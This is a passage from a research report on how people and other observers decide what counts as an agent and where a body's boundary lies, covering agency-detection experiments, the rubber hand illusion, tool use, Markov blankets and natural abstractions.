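Viewers agreed less about what the agents wanted. Heider and Simmel asked a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, but only half told the most common story, in which two men fight over a woman. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, although the questions encouraged this by mentioning persons. Their stories varied widely, and included ones about a man struggling with Fate, an executioner and a prisoner, and parents arguing over a child.

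The triangles have no wishes, so nobody could be right or wrong about what they want. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025) argue in *Belief as explanation* that the viewers weren't making a mistake. Heider and Simmel designed the shapes to move like agents, and the viewers described the scene they thought the film-makers wanted to portray. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents gives a similar answer. The triangle on the film would do the same thing whatever its actions led to, so it isn't an agent, but the triangle together with its animators is one.

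### Chasing in Berlin and the Amazon

In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005) used moving shapes with real intentions behind them. Participants in Berlin worked in pairs, each person steering an arrowhead around a computer screen. The researchers told each pair which of six interactions to act out (chasing, courting, following, guarding, fighting or playing) but not how. A third person watched the arrowheads and guessed the interaction, and all three earned a Deutschmark for each correct guess.

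Twelve other German adults then watched some of the recordings and chose which of the six interactions each one showed. They were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. They did best on chasing (88 percent) and courting (85 percent) and worst on guarding (63 percent).

To find out whether this depended on a shared culture, Barrett and colleagues showed shorter clips to Shuar adults, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon and had almost never used a computer. The Shuar adults chose between two interactions for each clip, so they would have been right about 50 percent of the time by guessing.

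| Correct answers | 40 German adults | 23 Shuar adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | 73% | 80% |
| Fighting | 83% | 71% |
| Following | 80% | 75% |
| Playing | 83% | 88% |
| All four | 80% | 79% |

The overall scores were almost identical, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically reliable. But 80 percent on a choice between two is less impressive than 75 percent on a choice among six. If people either recognized a clip or guessed at random, they recognized 60 percent of the clips in the first case and 70 percent in the second. Barrett and colleagues also kept only the clips that earlier judges found easiest, and they didn't test courting or guarding with the Shuar.

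A more important limit is that a person was steering every shape, and participants could not answer that a shape was not an agent. The experiment therefore shows that Germans and Shuar agree about what agents are doing, but not whether they would agree on which moving things are agents.

Other research suggests that people across cultures agree about simple movements. In *Comparing Biological Motion Perception in Two Distinct Human Societies*, Pica, Jackson and colleagues (2011) showed Mundurucu people in the Brazilian Amazon point-light displays, which reduce a walking person or animal to a few moving dots. The participants readily saw which way the figures were walking. Agreement is weaker for subtler intentions. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Tsimane' people in Bolivia judged which of two movements was meant to communicate something.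 They chose the one the researchers expected on 56 to 63 percent of trials, where chance was 50 percent. Even within one culture, Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, found little evidence that adults watching someone grasp an object in a natural scene could tell from the movement whether the person was going to drink from it or move it.

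### The price of missing a lion

People could agree on which things are agents and still be wrong. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed in 1980 that humans routinely mistake other things for humanlike agents, and that religion grew out of these mistakes. The psychologist Justin Barrett (not the Barrett of the Shuar experiment) later named the supposed mechanism the hyperactive agency detection device. Both thought it evolved because missing a real agent is more harmful than imagining one that isn't there.

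Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives a general rule that covers the earlier example of an animal fleeing from sudden movements. If running always prevents an attack, the animal should run whenever the probability of danger is greater than the loss from running divided by the loss from an attack. If running uses 100 calories and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, the threshold is 1 percent.

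Some noises are more suspicious than others, so running from every noise isn't always the best policy. For example, an animal might hear 1,000 noises, ten of them made by lions. Of the 1,000, 901 are rustles (one made by a lion), 83 are snaps (three made by lions), and 16 are heavy treads (six made by lions). With Nesse's costs, the animal's possible rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Flights | False alarms | Attacks | Total cost in calories |
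|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never run | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Run from treads | 16 | 10 | 4 | 41,600 |
| Run from treads and snaps | 99 | 90 | 1 | 19,900 |
| Run from everything | 1,000 | 990 | 0 | 100,000 |

Running from treads and snaps gives an animal the lowest expected loss, although ten of every eleven flights are false alarms. If the animal wanted only to be right as often as possible, it would never run, because even a tread is more likely to be harmless than not.

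The calculation explains why an animal should sometimes run when there is no lion, but it doesn't show that the animal should believe there is one. An animal could correctly judge that a snap has a 4 percent chance of being a lion and run anyway, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. A mouse and an elephant hearing the same snap could agree about that chance and act differently, because a lion threatens them differently. Inferring a bias in perception from a bias in action requires a further assumption, such as that animals could more easily evolve to see lions that aren't there than to be cautious.

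### Testing for false alarms

Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tested whether danger makes people detect agents that aren't there, and found that none of their frightening conditions increased false detections. Their six experiments, with 233 people, used frightening pictures, horror music or a dark basement in virtual reality. The participants then looked for a walker among moving dots, listened for a voice in white noise, or judged whether shapes were moving intentionally. In the walker and voice tasks, people were generally biased towards answering that nobody was there.

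With the moving shapes, by contrast, people had a slight overall bias towards seeing intention, and horror music didn't increase it. They saw intention in 55 percent of clips in which the shapes moved randomly, but in only 10 percent of clips in which the shapes bounced off things mechanically. People may therefore be more inclined to see purpose in something visible than to imagine that somebody is hiding.

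A defender of the theory could object that the music and pictures were only mildly frightening and had nothing to do with the walkers. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, answered this by making the agents themselves the threat. In a preregistered experiment, people spent five minutes in a foggy virtual forest and pressed a button whenever they detected a "being", though there were none. The researchers told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral, and led both groups to expect the same number of beings.

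The data from 199 people are inconclusive. The group expecting hostile beings reported an average of 4.89 beings and the other group 3.08, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.060). A further test couldn't rule out an effect large enough to matter. People who were more anxious reported more beings, but they rated their anxiety after leaving the forest, so seeing things in the fog may have made them anxious.

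### Expecting company

Andersen (2019), in *Predictive coding in agency detection*, proposes that people detect agents that aren't there because of their expectations. On this account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and combines these predictions with the evidence by something like Bayes' rule. It relies more on expectation when the evidence is poor.

Suppose two walkers see a dim shape on a path. One starts with a probability of 0.75 that it is a person, and the other starts with 0.25. In thick fog, a person and a bush would look the same, so neither walker's probability changes. Then the fog thins, and they see something 20 times as likely if the shape is a person as if it is a bush. Their probabilities rise to 0.98 and 0.87, which removes most of the disagreement.

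Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, tested 74 people with point-light walkers. They told half the participants that 75 percent of the displays contained a walker and the other half that 25 percent did, when the true figure was 50 percent for everyone. The group told 75 percent answered "yes" more readily, and the difference between the groups was about twice as large with the most visual noise as with the least. But noise also made both groups more inclined to answer "no". This is the opposite of what a "better safe than sorry" rule predicts, although missing a walker on a laboratory screen does no harm.

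In the experiment, expectations may have changed people's answers without changing what they saw. Someone who believes that 75 percent of the displays contain walkers has good reason to answer "yes" when a display is too unclear to tell. The 26 participants who guessed the study's purpose early showed almost no effect, which suggests that at least part of the effect came from how people chose to answer. Sasaki and Cohen (2019) argue in *Explaining agency detection within a domain-specific, culturally attuned model* that culture could tune a specialized agency detector, so an effect of expectation wouldn't rule out such a detector.

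If Andersen is right, observers who start with different expectations should come to agree on which things are agents as they get a better look. That would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for people and animals, since anyone who sees a shape in the fog can walk over and check what it is.

### Rivers and stones

Getting a better look doesn't settle whether a river is an agent. Many communities treat some rivers, plants, stones or winds as beings that act and respond, which anthropologists call animism. According to the hyperactive-detection theory, these beliefs begin as false alarms. Willard and Russell-Wilks disagree, because many spirits have no body that anyone could glimpse, and people who see a face in a cloud normally correct the impression within about a quarter of a second. They think people attribute minds to things like the weather through slow, deliberate thought,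 when they want to explain something important, such as a drought, and have no simpler explanation.

This account doesn't attribute animism to faulty perception, but it still treats a river spirit as a stopgap that better science would replace. Some anthropologists have argued that animism is a different theory of what an agent is. In 1960, Irving Hallowell described his work with Ojibwe people in Canada, whose language classes stones as grammatically animate. When he asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive, the man thought for a long time and said no, but some were. In 1999, Nurit Bird-David described Nayaka foragers in southern India, one of whom said that a stone had come towards her while she was digging for roots. Bird-David argued that the Nayaka recognize other persons by relating to them and noticing how they respond, rather than by asking what they are made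 of.

Neither account sounds like an overly sensitive detector. The old man was selective, and he considered the question before answering. A careful theory can still be wrong. If someone holds that a river floods when people insult it, anyone can test that by recording insults and floods. But animists also hold views about how people should behave towards the river, which such a record wouldn't test. A geologist and the old man could trace the same edge around a stone, so they don't disagree about its boundary as an object.

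People within industrial societies also disagree about which things are agents. Szymanek and colleagues mention a survey in which about a fifth of Americans said they had witnessed a ghost.

### Machines

Computers can behave like agents without looking or moving like animals. Maij and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Carey Morewedge using a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Players more often thought they were facing a human rather than a computer when the outcome was bad for them. Six-month-olds showed a similar bias, attributing a goal to a mechanical claw only if it had slammed a box shut.

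In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most thought it at least possible that these systems have experiences, and people who used them more often were more inclined to think so. Familiarity might give people better evidence, or fluent conversation might set off the same response as Heider and Simmel's triangles. A survey can't show which explanation is right. People's answers may also have changed since then because newer systems carry out long tasks on their own.

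People distinguish being an agent from having experiences. In a 2007 survey, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the minds of characters including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. The answers varied along two main dimensions, which the researchers called experience (such as feeling pain or fear) and agency (such as planning and self-control). People attributed some agency and almost no experience to the robot, and the reverse to the baby. They were more reluctant to harm characters they rated higher in experience, and thought those they rated higher in agency deserved more punishment for doing wrong.

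### Same outline, different agent

Whether something is an agent, where it ends, and whether it matters morally are separate questions, and people can agree on one while disagreeing on the others. Two people can agree on exactly where a tree ends but disagree about whether it is an agent. With a chatbot, two users may both call it an agent, but one means a single conversation, while the other means the trained network that answers thousands of people at once. A chatbot has no visible edge for them to agree on. New Zealand has recognized the Whanganui River as a legal person since 2017, and the law defines it as a whole that runs from the mountains to the sea and has metaphysical as well as physical elements. Someone who accepted that the river was a person but pictured only the flowing water would still get its legal boundary wrong.

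It is fairly easy to get from object boundaries to agent boundaries for people, dogs and birds, because they move by themselves and respond to one another within seconds. Observers from very different societies seem to interpret such movements in much the same way. The agent's boundary is then roughly that of the moving object, though it is unclear whether to include things like a walking stick. For trees, rivers and software, an observer also needs a theory of agency, and people hold different ones. Kenton and colleagues' test could settle whether a thing would adapt if its actions had different effects, but a person who regards a river as an ancestor has no reason to accept that as the test of agency.

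Learning to outline objects exactly as people do would not enable a machine to identify which ones are agents. If its designers programmed it never to cut into an agent without consent, it might cut down a tree that a village regards as a person, or leave a lawn unmowed because it classified the grass as an agent.

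## How stable is the boundary people feel around their own bodies?

So far, this report has considered the boundary an onlooker draws around a person. People also feel a boundary from the inside, which they could use to judge whether a stick or an artificial hand is part of them. Experiments suggest that this felt boundary can move within a minute. It moves according to rules that most people share, but it often ends up different from what anyone else in the room can see.

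A person's boundary can mean several things. The skin is a physical surface that anyone can find by looking or touching. Ownership is the feeling that a hand or foot is one's own. The body schema is the information about the body's size and position that guides movement, mostly without awareness. If you wake up with a numb arm, your skin hasn't changed, but the arm may feel like somebody else's. *Age-related differences in embodying a tool under visual deprivation* (2026) also distinguishes ownership from agency, the feeling of controlling what something does. A person can control a crane without feeling that it is part of their body.

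### A rubber hand

In 1998, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen seated ten people, each with the left arm hidden behind a screen, and asked them to keep looking at a life-sized rubber left hand. They then used two small paintbrushes to stroke the rubber hand and the hidden hand in time with each other. After ten minutes, the participants reported that they seemed to feel the brush they could see. Eight of the ten described the rubber hand as their own without prompting.

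A second experiment measured where people felt their hidden left hand to be. With their eyes closed, they slid their right index finger along the underside of the table until it seemed level with the left. After synchronised stroking, their answers had shifted an average of 23 millimetres towards the rubber hand. In a comparison group, the experimenters stroked the real and rubber hands slightly out of time, and answers shifted 13 millimetres the other way. The synchronised group reported feeling the illusion 42 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the other group.

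Later experiments found several limits on the illusion. Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, report that it usually begins within about 10 to 15 seconds, but most people don't feel it if the strokes on the two hands are more than about 300 milliseconds apart. According to *Scrambled body differentiates body part ownership from the full body illusion*, it also fails if the experimenter turns the rubber hand by 90 degrees or replaces it with a wooden stick. Tsakiris, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Hands only illusion*, changed a plain wooden block into a wooden hand in stages, and concluded that people come to feel ownership of things that look like body parts but not of other objects. The resemblance can be loose, since *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment* cites experiments in which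 people felt ownership of metal hands and of hands with a different skin colour.

The rule about shape may apply only to things people watch passively. *The toolish hand illusion* describes an experiment in which people reported some ownership of a virtual balloon that changed size and colour as they moved their hand. When other researchers brushed a balloon that stayed the same, ratings of ownership never rose reliably above neutral.

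Measuring how far the felt position of a person's hand drifts is a poor substitute for asking them what they feel. *The Rubber Hand Illusion* reports an experiment in which felt position drifted 6.5 centimetres after synchronised stroking and 3.9 centimetres after unsynchronised stroking, a difference that chance could explain. Only the synchronised group agreed that the rubber hand felt like theirs. So where people feel a hand is and whether they feel it is theirs can vary separately.

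### One hand or two?

On the Bayesian account, people feel that the rubber hand is theirs when they infer that what they see and what they feel have a common cause. Samad, Chung and Shams (2015), in *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference*, used this idea to explain why the stroking is needed. The seen hand and the felt hand are in slightly different places, which is evidence against a common cause. The matching touches can outweigh that evidence, because seeing and feeling a brushstroke at the same moment would be quite a coincidence if they were separate events.

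In *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership* (2022), Chancel, Ehrsson and colleagues tested this account's prediction that people will tolerate longer delays when they can't see clearly. Robots tapped the real hand and the rubber hand either together or up to half a second apart, while special glasses added visual noise. After each series of taps, people answered whether the rubber hand had felt like their own. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

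| Visual noise | Taps together | Rubber hand tapped 500 ms early | Rubber hand tapped 500 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 13% | 10% |
| 30% | 96% | 21% | 18% |
| 50% | 95% | 26% | 29% |

In the model, an observer measures a delay of *x* between the seen and felt taps, then uses Bayes' rule to update the odds that they have a common cause. An observer can use the same method to decide whether two edges in a photograph belong together. The best-fitting value of *p*, the probability of a common cause before any taps, averaged 0.80, so the odds start at 4 to 1. If the taps have a common cause, the real delay is zero and *x* reflects only timing errors, which had an estimated standard deviation of 116 milliseconds with a clear view and 178 with the most noise. If they have separate causes, *x* also reflects a real delay. In the model, these real delays are spread out like those in the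 experiment.

Suppose the observer measures a delay of 300 milliseconds. With a clear view, that delay is about 0.15 times as likely with a common cause as with separate ones. This lowers the odds of a common cause to about 0.6, a probability of 0.38, and the observer answers "no". With the most noise, the delay is about 0.7 times as likely with a common cause as with separate ones, the probability of a common cause is 0.74, and the observer answers "yes". A rival model, in which people apply the same limit on delay however well they can see, fitted people's answers slightly worse.

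This kind of reasoning may not be limited to humans. Chancel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which monkeys and people reached for targets while looking at a displaced image of their arm. A common-cause model fit the reaching errors of both.

### How much is suggestion?

People who see a rubber hand brushed in time with their own can probably guess what they are supposed to feel. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* that some participants produce the experience to match what they expect, much as a hypnotised person may find that an arm won't move. They tested 353 students for hypnotisability and for the rubber hand illusion. Students who were more hypnotisable agreed more strongly that they had felt the illusion, as did those who expected it more. Hypnotisability accounted for about 9 percent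 of the variation in these ratings and 2 percent of the variation in drift, the shift in where people judged their own hand to be.

These are only correlations. Lush and colleagues had also tried to change what students expected by telling one group that synchronised stroking would produce the illusion and another that unsynchronised stroking would. The instructions made no clear difference to their expectations, so the experiment couldn't show that expectations cause the illusion.

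Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*. More hypnotisable students gave higher ratings after both synchronised and unsynchronised stroking, so hypnotisability didn't predict the difference between the two conditions. Even the least hypnotisable quarter reported the illusion when the strokes were synchronised. Lush and Seth (2022) replied that the comparison isn't fair, because people expect more from synchronised stroking, and that those who can't produce the experience might give the answer they think the experimenter wants. When they analysed the questionnaire's statements separately, they found that students agreed fairly strongly that they had felt touch where they saw it, but the predicted rating for feeling that the rubber hand was their own reached even mild agreement only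 among the most hypnotisable 31 percent.

Drift has the same problem. Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021) found in *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* that people also expect the usual results on measures such as drift and how much they sweat when something threatens the rubber hand. Frisco, Bruno and Romano (2026) found in *Trust me, you are there*, an experiment with a virtual hand, that misleading information alone changed where participants felt their hand to be, but that participants' sense that the virtual hand was part of them increased only after the illusion itself.

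Slater and Ehrsson used statistical models of Lush's data to compare the effects of synchronous stroking, hypnotisability and the expectations students had reported. Synchrony mattered two to three times as much as either of the other factors. Suggestion is therefore unlikely to explain everything, although a single rating beforehand may not capture all that a person comes to expect during the experiment.

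Some newer methods rely less on agreement with a statement. *Disentangling visually driven tactile predictions from multisensory integration in body ownership* (Lanfranco, Chancel and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which robots tapped two rubber hands, one of them 50 to 200 milliseconds out of time, and people chose which felt more like their own. Hiding the robot's approach to one hand made people less inclined to choose that hand, but they were just as good at telling synchronised taps from delayed ones. Someone could do this task by picking the hand whose taps were better timed, without feeling that either hand was theirs. Chancel and colleagues' experiment partly answers this objection. The same people judged ownership in some trials and simultaneity in others, and the best-fitting *p* was higher for ownership, so the two judgments weren't identical.

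Litwin, Kubik and Longo (2025), in *Novel method for rubber hand illusion strength measurement*, had people arrange pictures of bodily experiences on a screen, putting similar ones close together. The pictures included an empty glove, a cramped muscle and a normal body. People placed the rubber hand much further from the glove after synchronised stroking than after unsynchronised stroking (0.92 units compared with 0.24), but no closer to the normal body. The rubber hand seems to have stopped feeling like an object without coming to feel like an ordinary hand.

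The evidence favours a real effect of timing that suggestion strengthens, at least in ratings. *Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control* describes a plan for a more direct test, using suggestion to reverse the effect. The participants are in the top 10 percent for controlling their experience in response to suggestion. If they felt more ownership of the rubber hand when the strokes were out of time than when they were in time, that would be strong evidence against a common-cause account based only on the senses, at least for them.

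### Rakes and rods

People also seem to extend their sense of their bodies when they use tools. In the 1990s, Atsushi Iriki and colleagues trained macaques to pull in food with a rake, and recorded from brain cells that respond both to touch and to the sight of nearby things. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) includes their results for one cell. After the monkey had used the rake, the cell responded to food further from the hand than before, but it did not do so when the monkey merely held the rake.

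Tools affect human movement as well. *From embodying tool to embodying alien limb* describes experiments in which people, after using a long tool, reached the way people with longer arms do. When asked to point to the middle of their forearm, people who had practised with a stick pointed closer to the hand, as though the arm had grown.

A held rod can also work rather like a sense organ. William James wrote in the nineteenth century that a surgeon seems to perceive the end of the knife directly. In 2018, Luke Miller and colleagues showed that people can tell where a rod they are holding has been struck, and *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions* (2026) notes that this precision extends along the rod's whole length. The rod vibrates differently in the hand depending on where it is struck. *A Somatosensory Computation That Unifies Limbs and Tools* (Miller, Fabio and colleagues,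 2023) argues that people locate the blow by estimating its distance from the two ends of the rod, as they locate a touch on the forearm by its distance from the elbow and the wrist. *Alpha oscillations reflect similar mapping mechanisms for localizing touch* found almost identical patterns of brain rhythms when people located touches on a hand and on a tool.

Many researchers describe these findings as incorporating the tool into the body, but there are less dramatic explanations. The cells Iriki studied might represent the space within reach, which a rake extends, rather than the arm. *Body ownership and agency altered by an electromyographically controlled robotic arm* allows for either reading. Similar brain activity for rods and arms shows that people use similar methods to locate touch on both, but they could do this without confusing the two.

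People who use an artificial arm every day should provide the clearest evidence of whether practice with a tool makes it part of the body. *Against cortical reorganisation* describes a comparison between such users and people with two hands, based on activity in a visual brain area that responds to body parts. In people with two hands, the response to a picture of an artificial hand resembled the response to a real hand or to a tool, depending on which it looked like. In 32 experienced users, the responses to different kinds of artificial hand were more alike than in people with two hands. Experience seems to have made artificial hands a separate category rather than moving them into the category of hands.

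Changes in movement also don't always reach awareness. In *Somatosensory-guided tool use modifies arm representation for action*, people who had used a tool without seeing it moved their arms differently afterwards, but their estimates of their arm's length didn't change. Tools can also influence the rubber hand illusion, in which people feel that a fake hand is their own, so their effects aren't limited to the body schema. *Tool Embodiment* (Weser and Proffitt, 2019) tested this by having a rubber hand and a participant's hidden hand both hold a tool. The felt position of the hidden hand drifted towards the rubber hand if the way the tool worked matched the way the hand gripped it. Chopsticks can meet this condition because a pinching grip produces a pinching movement at the tips.

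### The owner and the onlooker

The felt boundary is flexible but not arbitrary. The illusion requires the strokes to coincide and the hand to be in a possible position, and nobody has to teach people these constraints. Some of them would make sense for any observer with a body, since sights and touches that match in time usually come from one event. The need for something hand-shaped is more specific to humans, and an octopus would presumably have a different requirement. The constraints aren't universal among humans either. Lanfranco and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 25 percent of people don't experience the illusion, and they excluded seven of their 35 volunteers for this reason.

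An onlooker to the experiment sees two hands, one of rubber and one behind a screen, and is never tempted to count the rubber one as part of the person. The participant and the onlooker may both be reasoning well. The participant has sensations of touch and position that the onlooker lacks, while the onlooker can see behind the screen. Removing the screen gives the participant the onlooker's evidence too, which should mostly end the disagreement. A walking stick is different because nothing is hidden. The walker and an onlooker can agree about where the skin ends and how the stick carries vibrations to the hand, and still draw different boundaries around the walker.

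A rule against crossing a person's boundary would have to specify which boundary it protects. If it protected whatever the person felt to be their body, it would forbid stabbing the rubber hand, which would only frighten them, but might allow cutting into an arm that had gone numb and felt like an object. The skin is a better guide in both cases, and an AI system could find it without knowing what anyone felt. But a rule based on the skin would let the system take away a blind person's cane or unstrap an artificial leg. Its designers could tell it to ask people which objects they regard as part of themselves, but the answers might depend on how it asked.

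## How far do boundaries change with scale, sensors and purpose?

Observers who differ more than a walker and an onlooker do have more reasons to disagree about where a boundary lies. They may track things of different sizes or over different lengths of time, perceive through different senses, or want different things. Each of these differences changes which boundary an observer uses, but some boundaries are still better than others.

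### From a molecule to a hive

A cell in a honeybee's gut has a membrane about two molecules thick. The membrane is a sharp edge to an observer who tracks cells over minutes, but much less definite to one who tracks single molecules. Its own molecules drift sideways, and water passes through it. *Psychotic Markov Blankets* (2023) describes how cells also take up some molecules, excrete others and pump ions across the membrane.

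Suppose that each millisecond, every ion inside a cell has one chance in a thousand of changing places with an ion outside. Of the original ions, 99.9 percent remain after a millisecond, 37 percent after a second, and fewer than one in 20,000 after ten seconds. An observer who followed individual ions would see the boundary disappear within seconds. But if the cell's pumps keep the ion concentration steady, an observer who measured only concentration would find that the boundary lasted as long as the cell.

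Timescale also changes which boundary stands out in a bee colony. Over an afternoon, each worker is a separate thing following its own path. Over several years, the colony persists but no worker does, since a summer worker lives about six weeks. The colony's boundary follows membership rather than a physical surface, so it includes a forager two kilometres away but excludes a bee from another hive that has come to steal honey, even when she is standing on the comb. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) likewise notes that a nerve cell's Markov blanket need not match its surface.

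Boundaries of this kind are nested. In the account given by *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), each cell keeps its own Markov blanket while many cells together form an organism with a larger one. Within the larger one, a whole cell can play the part of a sensor, an actuator or a piece of the interior. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) outlines a procedure for building the levels:

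1. Divide the smallest variables into groups, each with an interior and a Markov blanket.
2. Keep a few dominant patterns from each blanket and discard everything else.
3. Treat those patterns as the variables of the next level up, and repeat.

Boundaries can be nested, with each level larger and slower than the one below. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) follows such levels from a planet down to the compartments inside a cell, and suggests that "there is no privileged scale, other than the scale that 'matters'" for the thing in question. If so, the mathematics alone doesn't determine whether to draw the boundary around a bee or around its colony. This is less of a problem for the claim that good boundaries are few, because no group of 37 workers feeds, warms itself or reproduces as a unit, which leaves a gap between the bee and the colony.

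The levels don't always fit inside one another. *A Matter of Time* (2026) replaces the single blanket around an organism with many, some nested and some partly overlapping, for processes such as metabolism, sensing and repair. In winter, for example, honeybees cluster together and shiver their flight muscles to keep warm. This heating process involves muscles from thousands of bees but not their eyes, so a boundary around it cuts across every bee. The muscles work together to keep the colony alive, unlike the two halves of a trout-turkey, which do nothing together. A strict hierarchy of parts, like the one researchers inferred from outlines of photographs, can't represent such partial overlaps.

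Nesting also leaves open the dispute over where the mind ends. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, use Markov blankets to argue that a mind has several nested boundaries, some of which include objects outside the body. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy had used the same formalism to argue that perception and action separate the mind from everything outside it.

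### Sight, sonar, smell and electric fields

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts that observers who rely mainly on vision will learn different abstractions from those who rely on sonar or smell. A commenter replies that the two groups should still share many abstractions. The properties of a fish in a river show how both claims could be right.

| Property of the fish | Sight | Sonar | Smell | Electric sense |
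|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is now | Yes, in clear water | Yes | Very roughly | Yes, at close range |
| Whether its parts move together | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, at close range |
| Exact outline | Yes | Partly | No | Blurred |
| Colour | Yes | No | No | No |
| Where it was a minute ago | No | No | Often | No |

Sound travels through flesh much as it does through water, so in fish with a gas-filled swim bladder, most of the echo comes from the bladder, not the skin. Some river fish produce a weak electric field and sense how nearby objects distort it. This works because living tissue conducts electricity better than fresh water, and stone conducts it worse. Smell lingers and drifts, so an observer that could only smell might think of a fish as a moving source with no definite edge.

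Several senses can reveal an object's position, its rough size and which parts move together, but only sight reveals colour and only smell reveals scent. Position therefore comes close to meeting the redundancy condition for natural latents across senses, while colour doesn't. Infants and people with newly restored sight rely first on which parts move together.

A difference in how senses encode the world matters less than a difference in what they leave out. Another commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that colours which form a tight cluster under one numbering system may be scattered under another, so whether things belong together depends on the numbering. The answer given there is that the theory uses information, which doesn't depend on the numbering. If *f* is any one-to-one recoding of *X*, then

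I(*f*(*X*) ; *Y*) = I(*X* ; *Y*),

so an observer whose thermometer reads in Fahrenheit can find the same natural latents as one whose thermometer reads in Celsius. An observer with no thermometer may not.

Some animals can use one sense to recognize an object they know through another. In the 1990s, Adam Pack and Louis Herman found that a bottlenose dolphin that had examined an object only by echolocation could pick it out by sight, and vice versa. In 2016, Sarah Schumacher and colleagues reported a similar result for elephantnose fish, which they had trained to tell two objects apart using either vision or the electric sense. These experiments show that both senses carry enough information to identify the same object. They are weaker evidence that two observers, each with only one of the senses, would single out the same object, because each animal had used both senses all its life.

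The discussion under *Abstractions are not Natural* mentions deafblind people who learn to follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, and who come to use the same concepts as everyone else. This is partly copying, because they learn from people who already have those concepts, but it shows that a person can acquire most human concepts without sight or hearing.

### When do different goals need the same information?

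*Natural Abstraction*, an essay about which information different agents would prefer to keep, models an abstraction as a message that an agent writes to itself. The world is in some state *x*. The agent records a message φ(*x*) from a limited set, and then uses only the message to choose an action, π(φ(*x*)). Its score *U* depends on the state and the action. For an agent with that goal, the value of a way of recording is

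V(φ) = max over π of E[*U*(*x*, π(φ(*x*)))],

the average score it gets if it makes the best use of its messages. The problem is interesting only when there are too few messages to record everything that matters.

A hypothetical robot can remember only one yes-or-no fact about a street. A walker is on the left or the right, a shop is open or closed, and all four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the average score for three goals, with one point for success.

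| Goal | Robot remembers the walker's side | Robot remembers if the shop is open |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the walker | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bump into the walker | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deliver a parcel if the shop is open, otherwise turn back | 0.5 | 1 |

Two robots using the same abstraction is poor evidence that they share a goal. A robot trying to avoid the walker needs exactly the same information as one trying to bump into the walker, though their goals are opposite. Delivering a parcel requires different information, even though that goal is compatible with avoiding the walker.

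The essay starts from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. One way of recording is at least as good as another for every possible goal exactly when someone could produce the second set of messages from the first by discarding or scrambling information. A robot that remembered both facts would do at least as well as the others at any goal. But nobody can work out from the walker's side whether the shop is open, so neither one-fact robot is better for every goal. Any way of grouping the states is the best of its size for some goal, so if we allow all goals, the trout-turkey will be the ideal object for one of them.

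Agents agree more when they live in a common world, where different actions can lead to the same outcome, and care only about outcomes. One of the essay's examples works like a safe with two dials, one with four positions and one with five. An agent names the prize it wants and tries to match one of the dials. Matching the four-position dial succeeds 99 percent of the time, and matching the five-position dial always succeeds. If agents have room for only four messages, they should all record the four-position dial, whichever prize they want, because squeezing the five-position dial into four messages would reduce their success to 80 percent. If they have room for five, they should all record the five-position dial.

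Because the positions of the two dials are unrelated, one extra message replaces the best abstraction with a different one, even though nobody's goal has changed. In another of the essay's examples, agents agree when they have four messages and disagree when they have five. The essay suggests that such reversals may be uncommon in realistic environments but doesn't prove it. Boundaries might change in the same way, so a system with a much larger memory than ours could reasonably divide a street differently.

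The essay also proves a weaker result about averages over goals. Roughly, if the average treats the possible outcomes evenly, a message that lets an agent bring about more outcomes is worth at least as much as one that allows fewer. This resembles the argument that agents with many different goals would all seek power, because power keeps options open. The result gives some reason to expect most observers of a street to keep track of the people in it, since people affect so much of what happens there. But the model has no space, distance or parts, so we can't use it to work out where an observer would draw a person's edge. It also leaves out the work of calculating a message and assumes that agents use their messages perfectly.

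### Frames for a thermostat

Goals can also affect whether an observer counts something as an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to what it senses in order to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make a separate decision before judging each of these four conditions, and they call the set of decisions a reference frame.

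- **Boundary.** They take from the physicist Niels Bohr the example of a person with a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of what the person acts and observes with.
- **Source of action.** The answer depends on which causal variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues found in their work on discovering agents.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C fits the description "wants to set the room to 20 °C". A rock fits the description "wants to roll downhill". A goal under which every outcome scores zero fits any behaviour at all.
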